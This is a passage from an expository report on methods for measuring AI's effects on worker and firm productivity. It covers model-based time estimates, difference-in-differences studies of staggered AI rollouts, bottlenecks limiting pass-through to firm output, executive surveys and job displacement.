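| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch's headline comparison is a rise from 2% to 8%. The 2% figure covers only two days, so the rise from 1% in late 2025 is better evidence.

The 24-hour line depends on the models estimating absolute times correctly. They ranked pull requests by size very similarly, but on the median pull request the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true times were half the estimates, a "24-hour" day would contain 12 hours of work, which a determined engineer can manage without AI. A constant error would not create the upward trend, but an error that grew over time could. For example, AI-written code may have become longer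 and the models may have treated longer code as more work, though Epoch instructed them not to.

Epoch checked its estimates for 20 pull requests by letting the models reason for longer, which changed the median estimate by about 10%. Giving them the full code and file-reading tools made almost no further difference. This shows that the estimates are stable, but Epoch says it has no ground truth to check whether they are right. It also says that Deng's comparison with human estimates doesn't apply to its own results, because Epoch's models saw code changes and not transcripts. Like Deng, Epoch treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently.

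### What would validate these estimates

The most direct check would be to run the method alongside a randomized trial on the same tasks, with developers logging their hours and keeping their transcripts. Random assignment means that the AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks should take the same time on average without AI, so the model's estimates for the first group should average about the same as the recorded times for the second. If the model's average is three hours and the recorded average is an hour and a half, its factors are twice as high as they should be. Epoch's version could be tested task by task, because it needs only the finished code, which developers produce with or without AI. METR's first trial already has logged times for 110 tasks that developers finished without AI.

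Deng listed a comparison with a randomized trial as future work, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison as of early December 2026. Anthropic's test on 1,000 software tasks used recorded times, but Claude saw only each task's title and description, and the test did not measure time with AI. TFD's reanalysis compared forecasts with randomized results, but the forecasts came from developers, not a model.

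METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a newer randomized pilot. Participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. With Fable 5, they took about 4.4 hours to match the result reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everyone used AI, so the pilot can't show whether a model correctly estimates how long the work would take without it.

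Even a successful check would cover only the tasks that people agree to do without AI. Claude's errors varied with task length in Anthropic's test, so its accuracy on two-hour bug fixes is weak evidence of its accuracy on a 12-hour conversion that a developer refuses to do by hand. Work that people do only because AI makes it quick may never have a recorded time without AI to compare with.

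## Difference-in-differences studies of staggered rollouts

Most firms introduce AI tools without running a trial first, but many hand them out in stages because training takes time or licences cost money. The people still waiting for a tool can serve as a control group. Difference-in-differences studies compare the change in this group with the change among people who have the tool over the same period.

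Suppose two teams at a call centre each resolve 2.0 customer chats per person per hour. One team gets an AI tool, and its rate rises to 2.5. The other team's rate rises to 2.2 without the tool, perhaps because the company fixed a bug that had caused many awkward chats.

estimated effect = (change with the tool) − (change without it) = (2.5 − 2.0) − (2.2 − 2.0) = 0.3

A before-and-after comparison would attribute the first team's whole gain of 0.5 to the tool. Difference-in-differences uses the second team's gain of 0.2 to estimate what the first team would have gained without the tool. This estimate is correct only under the parallel trends assumption, that the first team would also have gained 0.2 without the tool.

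The two teams can start at different levels, but the researcher then has to decide what counts as a parallel trend. Suppose the team with the tool went from 2.0 to 2.5 chats an hour, while the team without it went from 1.0 to 1.1. Assuming equal absolute gains without the tool, the first team would have reached 2.1, and the effect is 0.4 chats an hour. Assuming equal percentage gains, it would have reached 2.2, and the effect is 0.3.

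### What a flat graph before the rollout proves

Researchers usually plot the gap between the two groups for each month before and after the rollout. A constant gap beforehand makes it more plausible that the groups would have kept moving together without the tool. But He, Miller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Speed at the Cost of Quality* that this assumption can't be tested directly, since it concerns what would have happened after the rollout. If the first team got a new manager on the day it got the tool, the gap would stay constant until that day and then jump, and the estimated effect of the AI would include the manager's effect.

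A graph can also look flat before the rollout because the data are noisy. Suppose the first team's chats per hour were already rising faster than the second's, by 0.05 each month. Four months before the rollout, the difference between the teams would be only 0.2 lower than at the rollout, which is too small to detect if each point on the graph has a margin of error of ±0.25. Six months after the rollout, the same drift would have added 0.3, as much as the whole estimated effect in the example.

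### The call-centre study

The best-known study of this kind is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023). It uses data on 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, at a large American company that sells business software to small firms. The AI tool ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that its vendor had trained further on customer conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. It followed each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

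The company rolled the tool out mainly between autumn 2020 and winter 2021. Agents first had to attend a three-hour online session, which only two people were available to teach, and the company had capped the number of agents it would pay for. Managers chose who went, and tried to send members of the same team to different sessions so that customers wouldn't be left waiting. The share of a typical team with the tool rose from about 5% in October 2020 to about 70% by January 2021. In total, 1,636 agents got it.

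Agents who never got the tool resolved an average of 1.7 chats an hour. Those who did get it averaged 2.0 beforehand and 2.5 afterwards. So a simple comparison of agents with and without the tool shows a gap of 0.8, but 0.3 of that was there before. The remaining 0.5 is a before-and-after difference, and part of it comes from agents getting better at the job with practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated these influences with a regression:

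chats resolved per hour = agent effect + month effect + experience effect + β × (1 if the agent has the tool, 0 if not) + error

The agent effect controls for lasting differences between agents, the month effect for anything that affected everyone, such as tax season, and the experience effect for how much agents usually improve with months in the job. With controls only for month and location, β is 0.47. Adding agent effects lowers it to 0.37, and adding experience effects lowers it to 0.30, which is 15% of the average before the tool arrived.

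Chats shortened by 3.7 minutes from about 43 minutes, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction barely changed. Subcontractors didn't always record whether a problem was solved, so the 15% figure is based on 12,295 of the 21,839 monthly records.

Newer and weaker agents gained most. Agents in the bottom fifth by earlier performance resolved 36% more chats an hour with the tool, while those in the top fifth had no significant gain and did slightly worse on problems solved and customer satisfaction. Agents in their first month gained about 0.7 chats an hour, and those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool passes on the habits of the best agents, who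 learn little from suggestions based on what they already do.

### Did the managers pick the winners?

Managers chose who was trained and may have picked agents who were about to improve anyway. To reduce this problem, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also estimated the gain using the date an agent's team first got the tool instead of the date the agent did. This estimate was larger, at 0.55 chats an hour. They also checked whether weak agents had just been having a bad spell. If so, the weakest agents should have rebounded and the strongest slipped back after the rollout, but output rose in both groups.

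The company had also run a randomized pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020, which could have been the best check, but the researchers had no record of who was in the control group. They instead compared the 22 agents who got the tool in the pilot with every agent who didn't have it, and found a gain of 0.20 chats an hour, with an interval from about 0.04 to 0.37. This is consistent with the main result but depends on the same parallel trends assumption, so it is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison would have been.

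*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on the e-commerce platform Alibaba, in which an AI assistant suggested diagnoses and solutions to customer service agents. Service got faster and customers' ratings rose, while the rate at which customers came back with the same problem hardly changed. Agents with the lowest initial ratings improved their ratings most, so the pattern of gains for weaker agents also appears at another company and under random assignment.

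The 15% figure comes from one early deployment. The rollout happened about two years before ChatGPT came out, at a company with a fairly stable product, customers who typed their questions, and a large archive of past conversations to train on. Current systems can answer many customers without an agent, and chats per agent-hour doesn't measure that work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying the result to other occupations and AI tools. They also had no data on wages or hiring, so the study can't show whether the company later employed fewer agents, which would take payroll records.

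### When early users become the control group

Agents at the call centre got the tool in different months, which economists call staggered adoption. The regression above, known as two-way fixed effects because of its agent and month effects, was the standard way to analyse such data for many years. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon found a fault in it by showing that its estimate is a weighted average of every possible two-group comparison in the data. *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences* (2021) describes how the regression uses late adopters as the control group for early ones, which is fine while the late adopters don't have the tool. But it then uses early adopters as the control group for late ones, even though the early adopters already have the tool.

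If the tool's benefit grows with practice, early adopters are still improving because of it when the late adopters start. The regression treats that improvement as a trend common to everyone and subtracts it from the late adopters' gain.

This gives the wrong sign in the following invented example. Without the tool, two offices of equal size would each resolve 2.0 chats an hour for three months. The tool helps a little in the first month and a lot in the second.

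| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early office (tool from month 2) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Late office (tool from month 3) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Effect on the early office | – | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Effect on the late office | – | – | +0.1 |

The tool never does any harm, and its average effect over the three office-months with the tool is about +0.27. With two offices and three months, the regression averages two comparisons:

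month 2, early office against late office: (2.1 − 2.0) − (2.0 − 2.0) = +0.1

month 3, late office against early office: (2.1 − 2.0) − (2.6 − 2.1) = −0.4

regression estimate = (0.1 − 0.4) ÷ 2 = −0.15

The company would conclude that the tool slows people down. The early office's +0.6 in month 3 enters the average with a weight of minus one half, so a larger gain there lowers the estimate. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, work through the same layout and show that negative weights are most likely in periods when most groups have the tool and for groups that have had it longest. If the effect were the same size in every office and month, the negative weights would not bias the estimate.

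Callaway and Sant'Anna proposed a remedy in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018). Their method estimates a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period:

effect on group g in month t = (change in g since the month before it got the tool) − (change over the same months in groups that still don't have it)

The researcher then averages these effects using explicit weights, for instance in proportion to the number of workers. Workers who already have the tool never serve as controls.

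If a third office of the same size never gets the tool and stays at 2.0, the method now gives +0.1 and +0.6 for the early office and +0.1 for the late one, which average to the correct +0.27. The old regression, run on the same nine numbers, gives +0.1. Adding the third office corrects the sign of the regression's estimate, but the regression still puts no weight on the early office's +0.6 gain.

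The remedy requires a comparison group without the tool. With only the original two offices, it can estimate the effect in month 2 but not in month 3, because by then everyone has the tool. It also still depends on parallel trends.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reran their analysis with four of these newer methods. The percentages here are relative to the pre-rollout average of 1.97 chats an hour.

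| Method | Extra chats resolved per hour | 95% interval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regression | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.36 | 15% |
| De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 | 11% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 0.49 | 0.37 to 0.61 | 25% |
| Sun and Abraham | 0.52 | 0.34 to 0.71 | 26% |
| Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess | 0.58 | 0.44 to 0.71 | 29% |

"Generative AI at Work" describes its five estimates as similar, and all five show a clear gain. But three of the four newer methods put the gain at 25% or more, and the confidence interval from Callaway and Sant'Anna's method doesn't overlap with the one from the standard regression. The evidence that the tool helped is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the 15% figure, which could easily be too low.

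### Patchy use and faked use

All these methods need an adoption date for each worker or firm. At the call centre, that was the date an agent got access. Agents followed only 38% of the tool's suggestions on average, so the 15% gain is an effect of access. Agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month gained about 10%, and those who followed the most gained close to 25%. That doesn't show that following more suggestions would help everyone, since agents may follow the tool more when it suits their work better.

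Counting use instead of access doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because people can fake their use. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large Chinese medical-device company that opened an internal AI assistant to its office and sales staff in March 2025. After a month, only 14.8% had tried it. The chief executive's office then required all of these roughly 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Those who fell short were warned the first time and later fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

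By the end of June, 59% had used the assistant at least once. The researchers could read the queries and found that 31% either repeated one the employee had already sent that month or had nothing to do with work, which a chart of adoption would not show. Among people who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Activity more than doubled in the last few working days of the month, as people rushed to fill their quota.

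Staff complained that the target took too much time, and in July headquarters cut it to 100. Some branches took the memo announcing the cut as an order and others as a suggestion. Nineteen branches switched at once, eight switched later in the year, and 15 kept enforcing the old target until at least December. Gong and colleagues studied this staggered change and found that the lower target reduced queries by about 29 per person per month, of which 26 were repeated or off-task. The fall in useful queries was small enough to be due to chance.

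Relaxing the quota raised monthly sales per salesperson by 7%, with an interval of roughly 1% to 14%. The estimate comes from just over 500 people in eight branches, so a few local events could have had a large influence, though the result held up when the researchers left out each branch in turn. They can't tell whether sales rose because people wasted less time on the quota, used the assistant better, or stopped cramming at the end of the month. The 7% also doesn't measure what the assistant itself contributed. The original mandate had no control group because the company imposed it everywhere at once.

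Faked use also distorts the estimated effect of use. In the earlier example of 200 insurance clerks, an offer raised take-up by 40 percentage points and output by 8%, which implied that use raised output by 20%. If a quarter of those extra users had only typed junk to satisfy a manager, the offer would have raised genuine take-up by 30 points, and the effect on genuine users would be about 27%, assuming the junk took no working time.

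### Coding tools in open-source projects

Open-source programmers have no set date for starting to use AI tools, so researchers look for traces that the tools leave behind. He, Miller and colleagues studied Cursor, the AI code editor that most developers chose in METR's first trial. Projects that use Cursor often store a file of instructions for the AI alongside their code, and the researchers treated the date this file first appeared as the adoption date. They matched 806 projects that had the file, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects without one.

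The number of lines of code added rose three- to five-fold in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Over the whole period after adoption, projects added about 29% more lines, and the number of commits (saved sets of changes) was indistinguishable from what it would have been without adoption.

Code quality fell and stayed lower. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely bugs and bad practice rose by 30%, and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%. Much of this was because the projects had grown. After the researchers adjusted for size, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, but the code was still about 9% more complex than in comparable projects. A study that measured only speed in the first two months would have reported a large gain and missed the decline in quality.

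He and colleagues estimate that more complex code slows a project down later, but that complexity would have to triple to cancel Cursor's benefit, so this can't fully explain why the gain faded. Many developers probably stopped using Cursor. The file stays in the project after they stop, so it shows only that somebody tried the tool. Developers on projects without the file may also use ChatGPT or Copilot without leaving a trace. The estimates therefore measure the effect of visibly adopting Cursor compared with whatever programmers normally did in 2024 and 2025.

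Coding agents show a similar pattern. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) counted a project as adopting an agent when it received its first pull request from one. In projects with no sign of an earlier AI editor, commits rose by 36% and complexity by 35%. In projects with signs of one, commits rose by 3% and complexity by 43%. But two months before adoption, complexity in the second group was already significantly higher than in the matched projects. The researchers don't consider this a clear failure of parallel trends, but they call it concerning, and it makes the 43% less reliable.

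### Why adoption dates are rarely accidental

Firms and projects choose when to adopt AI, often for reasons that also affect their output. A company that has just won several large customers has money for new tools and plenty of work to do, so its output would have risen even without the tools.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) describes four projects that started using the coding agent OpenHands. Activity was low and fairly flat for six months beforehand, then rose from 151 commits in total to 752 over the months that followed. In one project the immediate increase was 103-fold. The paper presents these numbers as descriptive only, because it has no control group for them. The 103-fold increase seems more likely to reflect someone's decision to get serious about the project, and to adopt an agent as part of that, than the effect of the agent alone. Activity can be flat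 before adoption in such cases because the decision is sudden.

To account for growth, He, Miller and colleagues matched each Cursor project with others that used the same language and had a similar pattern of activity over the previous six months. This accounts for growth that has already begun and shows up in GitHub's records, but not for the effect of a new lead programmer or a grant that arrives the next month.

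A new manager can cause a similar problem inside a firm, because the person who buys the AI tool may also cancel meetings, replace weak staff and change how the team counts its output. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the coding-agent projects and found a gap that could reflect this kind of difference. Among projects where the agent was the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% in those without stored instructions for the AI and by 27% in those with them. The instructions may well help, but teams that write them are probably also more careful in other ways, which the researchers say may explain part of the gap.

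A reorganization that coincides with the rollout can bias the estimate. When a company merges its support teams in the same month that some agents get the tool, the merger's effect cancels out of the comparison if it affects agents with and without the tool equally, but the estimate includes that effect if the merger is confined to the teams that got the tool first. Comparisons between firms are more prone to this bias than comparisons within a single company, because each firm has its own reorganizations.

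The bias can also run in the opposite direction. If a firm adopts AI because it is losing customers and keeps losing them, the tool may look useless or harmful.

Rollout dates are most convincing when they depend on something unrelated to performance. The shortage of trainers at the call centre comes fairly close, although managers still chose who filled the training places. The ambiguous memo at the medical-device company also comes fairly close. Gong and colleagues found that nothing they could measure about a branch predicted when it switched, but branches whose managers read memos promptly may differ in ways they couldn't measure.

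A firm can remove doubt about how the rollout order was chosen by randomizing it. The electronics manufacturer in Cui's analysis did this, but its rollout was too quick to provide much evidence. A firm that already has to train people in batches could assign the batches at random at almost no cost, and would learn much more if it left a few months between the first and the last.

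## Whether workers' gains reach the firm's output

Most of the gains described so far are in one worker's part of the job, such as chats resolved or pull requests submitted. Pass-through is the share of a worker-level gain that appears in the firm's finished output. If programmers write 30% more code and their firm ships 10% more software, pass-through is about a third. It can be low even when researchers have measured the workers' gain correctly, because finishing a product takes work the AI tool doesn't speed up.

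### How bottlenecks absorb a gain

Suppose a team takes ten weeks to finish a software project. It spends five weeks on coding, two on code review (colleagues checking each change before it enters the product), and three on planning, testing and meetings. An AI tool then makes coding twice as fast.

| | Coding | Review | Everything else | Total | Extra projects per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
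| No AI | 5 weeks | 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| Coding twice as fast | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 7.5 | 33% |
| Coding twice as fast, slower review | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 8.5 | 18% |
| Instant coding | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 100% |

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, including five of coding and two of review. An AI tool that doubles coding speed cuts the project's time by 25%. If reviewers then have more code to read and more mistakes to send back, and review takes an extra week, the saving shrinks to 15%. If review took 4.5 weeks, the tool would save no time. Even a tool that wrote all the code instantly could at most double the team's output, because the other five weeks of work would remain.

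The table assumes that people who finish coding early can start the next project. Pass-through can be lower still when different people do each stage. Say a firm's coders produce 40 changes a week and its reviewers can check 44. If a tool doubles the coders' output to 80, the firm ships 44 changes, a gain of 10%, and another 36 join the queue every week. If AI-written changes also take 20% longer to check, the reviewers get through only about 37, fewer than the original 40. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, cites bottlenecks like these as one reason large gains in studies of single tasks don't show up in economy-wide data.

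### Code and finished work at 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether workers' gains reach the firm's output. It uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking what engineering teams do. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The records include code changes, tasks in the planning tool Jira, calendars, staff lists and use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, so the researchers could follow work from the first line of code to the live product.

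Firms adopted AI tools at different times, and Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design to compare early adopters with late adopters and non-adopters. They argue that the timing is close to accidental because a firm must first gather information, get security and legal approval and run a pilot, and how long this takes has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. This argument is reasonable for the month a firm starts but weaker for whether it adopts at all, since a firm keen on agents may be changing other things too.

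| Effect of a firm's adoption on | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% (not significant) | 30% |
| Commits | 9% | 20% |
| Pull requests | 5% (not significant) | 23% |

These figures are lower than those in many other studies, probably because they average over everyone at the firm, including engineers who never use the tool.

Chen and Stratton measured finished output by the number of Jira issues and epics resolved. An issue is a single piece of work that closes once the code is running in the live product, and an epic is a whole feature or project. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted assistants or agents, but the increases were small enough to be due to chance. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase in output of more than 12%.

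So finished output grew more slowly than code, but agents may still have increased it. The data are compatible with a true gain of 12%, which would be 40% of the gain in lines of code and 60% of the gain in commits, and with a true gain of zero, which would mean that none of the coding gain reached finished output.

Counting issues would understate the gain if firms had started putting more work into each one. To check for this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found that the average did not change after adoption. The prediction can use only the issue's records, so the check could miss engineers doing the same issue more thoroughly.

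They attribute the low pass-through of agents to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revising, and reviewers left more comments. One would expect this if agents produce more code than reviewers can absorb and more of it needs fixing. Firms can also respond by reviewing less, as the company that set out to double its pull requests did.

Slower review doesn't prove that review limited output. If managers plan roughly the same number of issues each quarter, engineers can't resolve many more than that, however fast they work. Discussing a preliminary version of the paper, Jellyfish also suggested that engineers may spend the time they save on testing or cleaning up old code, and that firms may be using AI for low-risk chores instead of features customers would notice. Extra testing and cleanup would be real gains that a count of issues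 misses. Jellyfish has an interest in the answer, since it sells measurement tools to these firms.

Chen and Stratton also looked for effects on jobs, counting total staff from LinkedIn and engineering staff from the people active in the Jellyfish records. They could not attribute a significant change in either to AI. For agents, the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff and more than 13.8% in engineering staff. Those limits would still allow a firm of 1,000 people with 200 engineers to lose 20 engineers because of agents, which is 10% of its engineers and 2% of its staff.

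According to Woodruff (2026, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*), Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November 2026 with data up to August, covering 445 million events at 655 firms. The estimates may have changed with the extra five months of data because agents were so new.

### Much more code, few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers using public GitHub activity and Microsoft's internal records of who used Copilot. Developers who used AI did up to 180% more coding, but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, which are packaged versions of a program that others can install. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* popularised these results.

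The study compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that a developer supervises, and autonomous agents that work alone and submit a pull request. It matched each adopter with a developer who had never adopted the tool and was active on the same date one year earlier. Using controls from a year earlier avoids a control group full of undetected AI users, but the estimate then includes the effects of anything else that changed on GitHub between the two years.

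The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column comes from a model of bottlenecks.

| Output | Interactive agents | Autocomplete | Autocomplete, predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% | 228% | (starting point) |
| Files changed | 187% | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 109% | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 65% | 11% | 19% |
| Projects worked on | 26% | 14% | 13% |
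| Releases | 20% | 10% | 9% |

In the model, each stage of production combines what arrives from the stage before with people's own effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and people's effort stays the same, then:

growth at the next stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ is how strongly a stage's output depends on what arrives from the stage before, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that material and human effort. Demirer and colleagues found that θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 fit the autocomplete results best, which makes ρ equal to −3. Lines of code grew by a factor of 3.28, so the number of files should grow by a factor of about 1.54:

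[0.75 × 3.28^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.54

Feeding 1.54 back in gives the prediction for commits, and repeating this step gives the rest of the column. A σ of 0.25 means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9.5%, compared with 9.1% for the 3.28-fold increase from autocomplete.

The model fits well, but it uses two adjustable numbers to match five results and assumes that both numbers are the same at every stage. Demirer and colleagues call it highly stylized. Interactive agents also exceeded its predictions at the middle stages. The researchers attribute this to agents helping directly with later work, such as preparing commits and pull requests, which would move the bottleneck closer to the finished product.

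The headline figures are easy to misread. The 180% gain in commits is the sum of three separate gains: 36% from autocomplete, 109% from interactive agents and 34% from autonomous agents. The autocomplete figure comes from people who adopted Copilot in 2022. The 30% gain in releases combines only the gains from autocomplete and interactive agents, because autonomous agents can't publish a release. Every figure is also an average of individual developers' percentage gains. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. Less active developers had the largest percentage gains, so total output rose by less than the averages in the table.

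The effect on releases is the least certain. The comparison includes only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, which excludes most of the sample. Releases rose by an estimated 29% among developers who adopted Claude Code, but the estimates were about 1% for Copilot's interactive agent and close to zero for Codex.

People may also adopt a tool just as they are getting busier. To check this, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Commits rose by 23% in the long run among developers who adopted one of them, Docker, a tool for packaging software. Even if busier people choosing new tools caused all of that increase, it would explain only about a fifth of the 109%. The effects of the two products were much smaller than those of the AI tools at every stage, but they also shrank somewhat from code to releases, so bottlenecks in AI-assisted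 work don't explain the whole pattern.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether people use the extra software. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 by April 2026, and new extensions for Google's Chrome browser more than doubled. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the marketplaces they tracked, and the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months went from 79% to 86%. This part of the study has no control group. Use may not have risen because the new apps are worse, or because people only have time for so many. An app that is valuable to five users would look like a failure in these data, and software that companies write for their own use doesn't appear in them.

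### What executives say

Both studies cover software. For the wider economy, the main source is surveys that ask managers what AI has done. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks run the US, UK and German surveys, which helps get busy executives to respond. The US and UK surveys recruit executives by phone to verify their identities, and don't pay them, because paid online surveys of executives attract impostors.

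The executives reported how AI had affected their firms' headcount and sales per employee over the past three years, and how they expected it to affect both over the next three.

| | Past three years | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Executives who see no effect on employment | over 90% | 63% |
| Average effect on employment | about zero | −0.7% |
| Executives who see no effect on productivity | 89% | 60% |
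| Average effect on productivity | +0.29% | +1.4% |

The expected fall in employment is about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expect larger effects than the average, with productivity up 2.3% and employment down 1.2%.

Executives didn't give these percentages themselves. They chose among five answers, from a large negative effect to a large positive one, with the line between small and large at 5%. Yotzov and colleagues counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. For future productivity, 25% of executives chose a small gain and 12% a large one:

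(0.25 × 2.5%) + (0.12 × 7.5%) ≈ 1.5%

Including the few who expected a loss lowers this to 1.4%. If the executives who chose "large" meant 15% on average, the result would be about 2.3%.

Executives' answers are good evidence about their own decisions. A finance director who left three posts empty because a chatbot now does the work knows the reason, which payroll records would not show. Executives' answers about the future are also evidence of their plans. British executives who predicted that AI would cut jobs expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people.

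Executives' answers about productivity are much weaker evidence. Sales per employee also depend on prices, customers and competitors, so an executive has to estimate what they would have been without AI, just as METR's developers had to estimate how long a task would have taken without it. Few executives could notice an effect of half a percent over three years. They may not know how much their staff use chatbots, and they can't easily tell when they have lost a customer to a rival that uses AI.

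Yotzov and colleagues defend the answers by showing that the executives forecast well. Firms whose executives predicted faster growth in sales and staff did grow faster over the following year, though in one sample a forecast ten points higher went with growth only about five points higher. This shows that executives know their own businesses, but not that they can tell how much of the growth is due to AI, because that figure never appears in the accounts for anyone to check later.

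The researchers also put the same questions to about 3,000 working Americans, who expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while American executives expected it to fall by 1.2%. The two groups don't come from the same firms, but their opposite predictions suggest that people's positions shape their answers.

The small effects so far are consistent with little of workers' gains reaching the firm's output, but also with workers using AI very little. In the same survey, employees spent an average of 1.8 hours a week using AI. If it doubled what they got done in that time, they would gain the equivalent of 1.8 hours in a 40-hour week, or 4.5%, before any bottlenecks reduced the gain. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't wouldn't show which explanation is right, because more productive firms were already more likely to adopt it.

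### Are the gains late or missing?

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. A common explanation for such findings is that firms have to reorganize before a new technology raises productivity. Retraining staff, changing who approves what and rewriting procedures costs money now and produces nothing to sell until later. Economists call the resulting dip and recovery in productivity a J-curve.

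McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied American factories, using data for 2017 and 2021 that they collected with the Census Bureau. Factories that adopted AI for production at first became less productive and less profitable, and the losses were concentrated in older businesses. Adopters also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. Early adopters that survived this period later grew faster on average, but averaging over the survivors makes the eventual payoff look more certain than it was. Fitting AI into a production line is also a much bigger job than giving programmers an agent.

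Executives' accounts give the argument mixed support. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found a gap of the kind Solow described, and they think it probably reflects revenue that has yet to arrive. But most firms had adopted AI only shallowly, mainly by buying subscriptions, and the typical firm had added little capital per worker, unlike in earlier waves of technology. Firms can reorganize without buying equipment, but if most have only bought subscriptions, there may be no reorganization under way that could produce gains later.

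A later rise in output wouldn't settle the question either, because the tools keep improving. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The developers' gain in commits fell back after the first weeks, levelled off, and then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Early users of Copilot's autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, showed no such rise. The researchers conclude that better models drove the growth more than practice did. To separate the effect of better models from that of reorganizing a firm, researchers could compare firms that use the same version of a tool in the same month but adopted it at different times. If reorganizing helps, the earlier adopters should do better.

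If gains are merely late, unfinished code should be piling up before release, like the half-finished goods in the factories. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, cites data on 28 million runs of the automated system CircleCI that fit this pattern, with heavy activity in the separate copies where developers draft changes and flat or falling activity in the main version that firms release. A backlog that later clears would support the delay argument, but one that keeps growing would mean that reviewers can't catch up and that firms would eventually have to discard some of the code.

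A firm that suspects review is its bottleneck can also test this directly. Among teams that already have agents, it could give a random half more reviewers or a better automated review tool, then count finished features in both halves. If output rises only in the half with more review capacity, review was keeping workers' gains from reaching the firm's output.

The delay argument also can't be tested unless it says how long the gains should take to appear. Coding agents came into wide use only in 2025, so Chen and Stratton's data to March 2026 cover about a year of that use at most. An upper limit of 12% after a year leaves room for late gains, but a limit of 2% or 3% after several years of heavy use would leave very little. Even then, researchers would have to look at costs, prices and hours as well as output, because a firm whose customers don't want more software may use the whole gain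 to produce the same amount with fewer people.

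## Attributing job losses to AI

Displacement is economists' term for the work lost when a firm uses AI to produce the same amount with fewer people. Those who lose out may be the firm's own staff, job applicants or workers at a rival firm, and each kind of displacement shows up in different records.

| What people lose | At the insurer | Records that show it | Records that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
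| Jobs they had | The company dismisses Jon | Layoff announcements, benefit claims, payroll records | Surveys of people still in the occupation |
| Jobs they would have got | Ines leaves and nobody replaces her | Payroll records of new hires by age and occupation | Layoff announcements |
| Hours or pay | Everyone moves to a four-day week | Tax and payroll records of hours and earnings | Counts of staff |
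| Customers | A rival insurer shrinks, and a freelance report-writer gets no more work | Records covering the whole market, including the self-employed | The insurer's own records |

None of these records gives the cause of a job loss. To find the cause, a researcher again needs a counterfactual. The obvious one is similar firms that don't use AI, but that comparison works badly for job losses.

### Customers won from rivals

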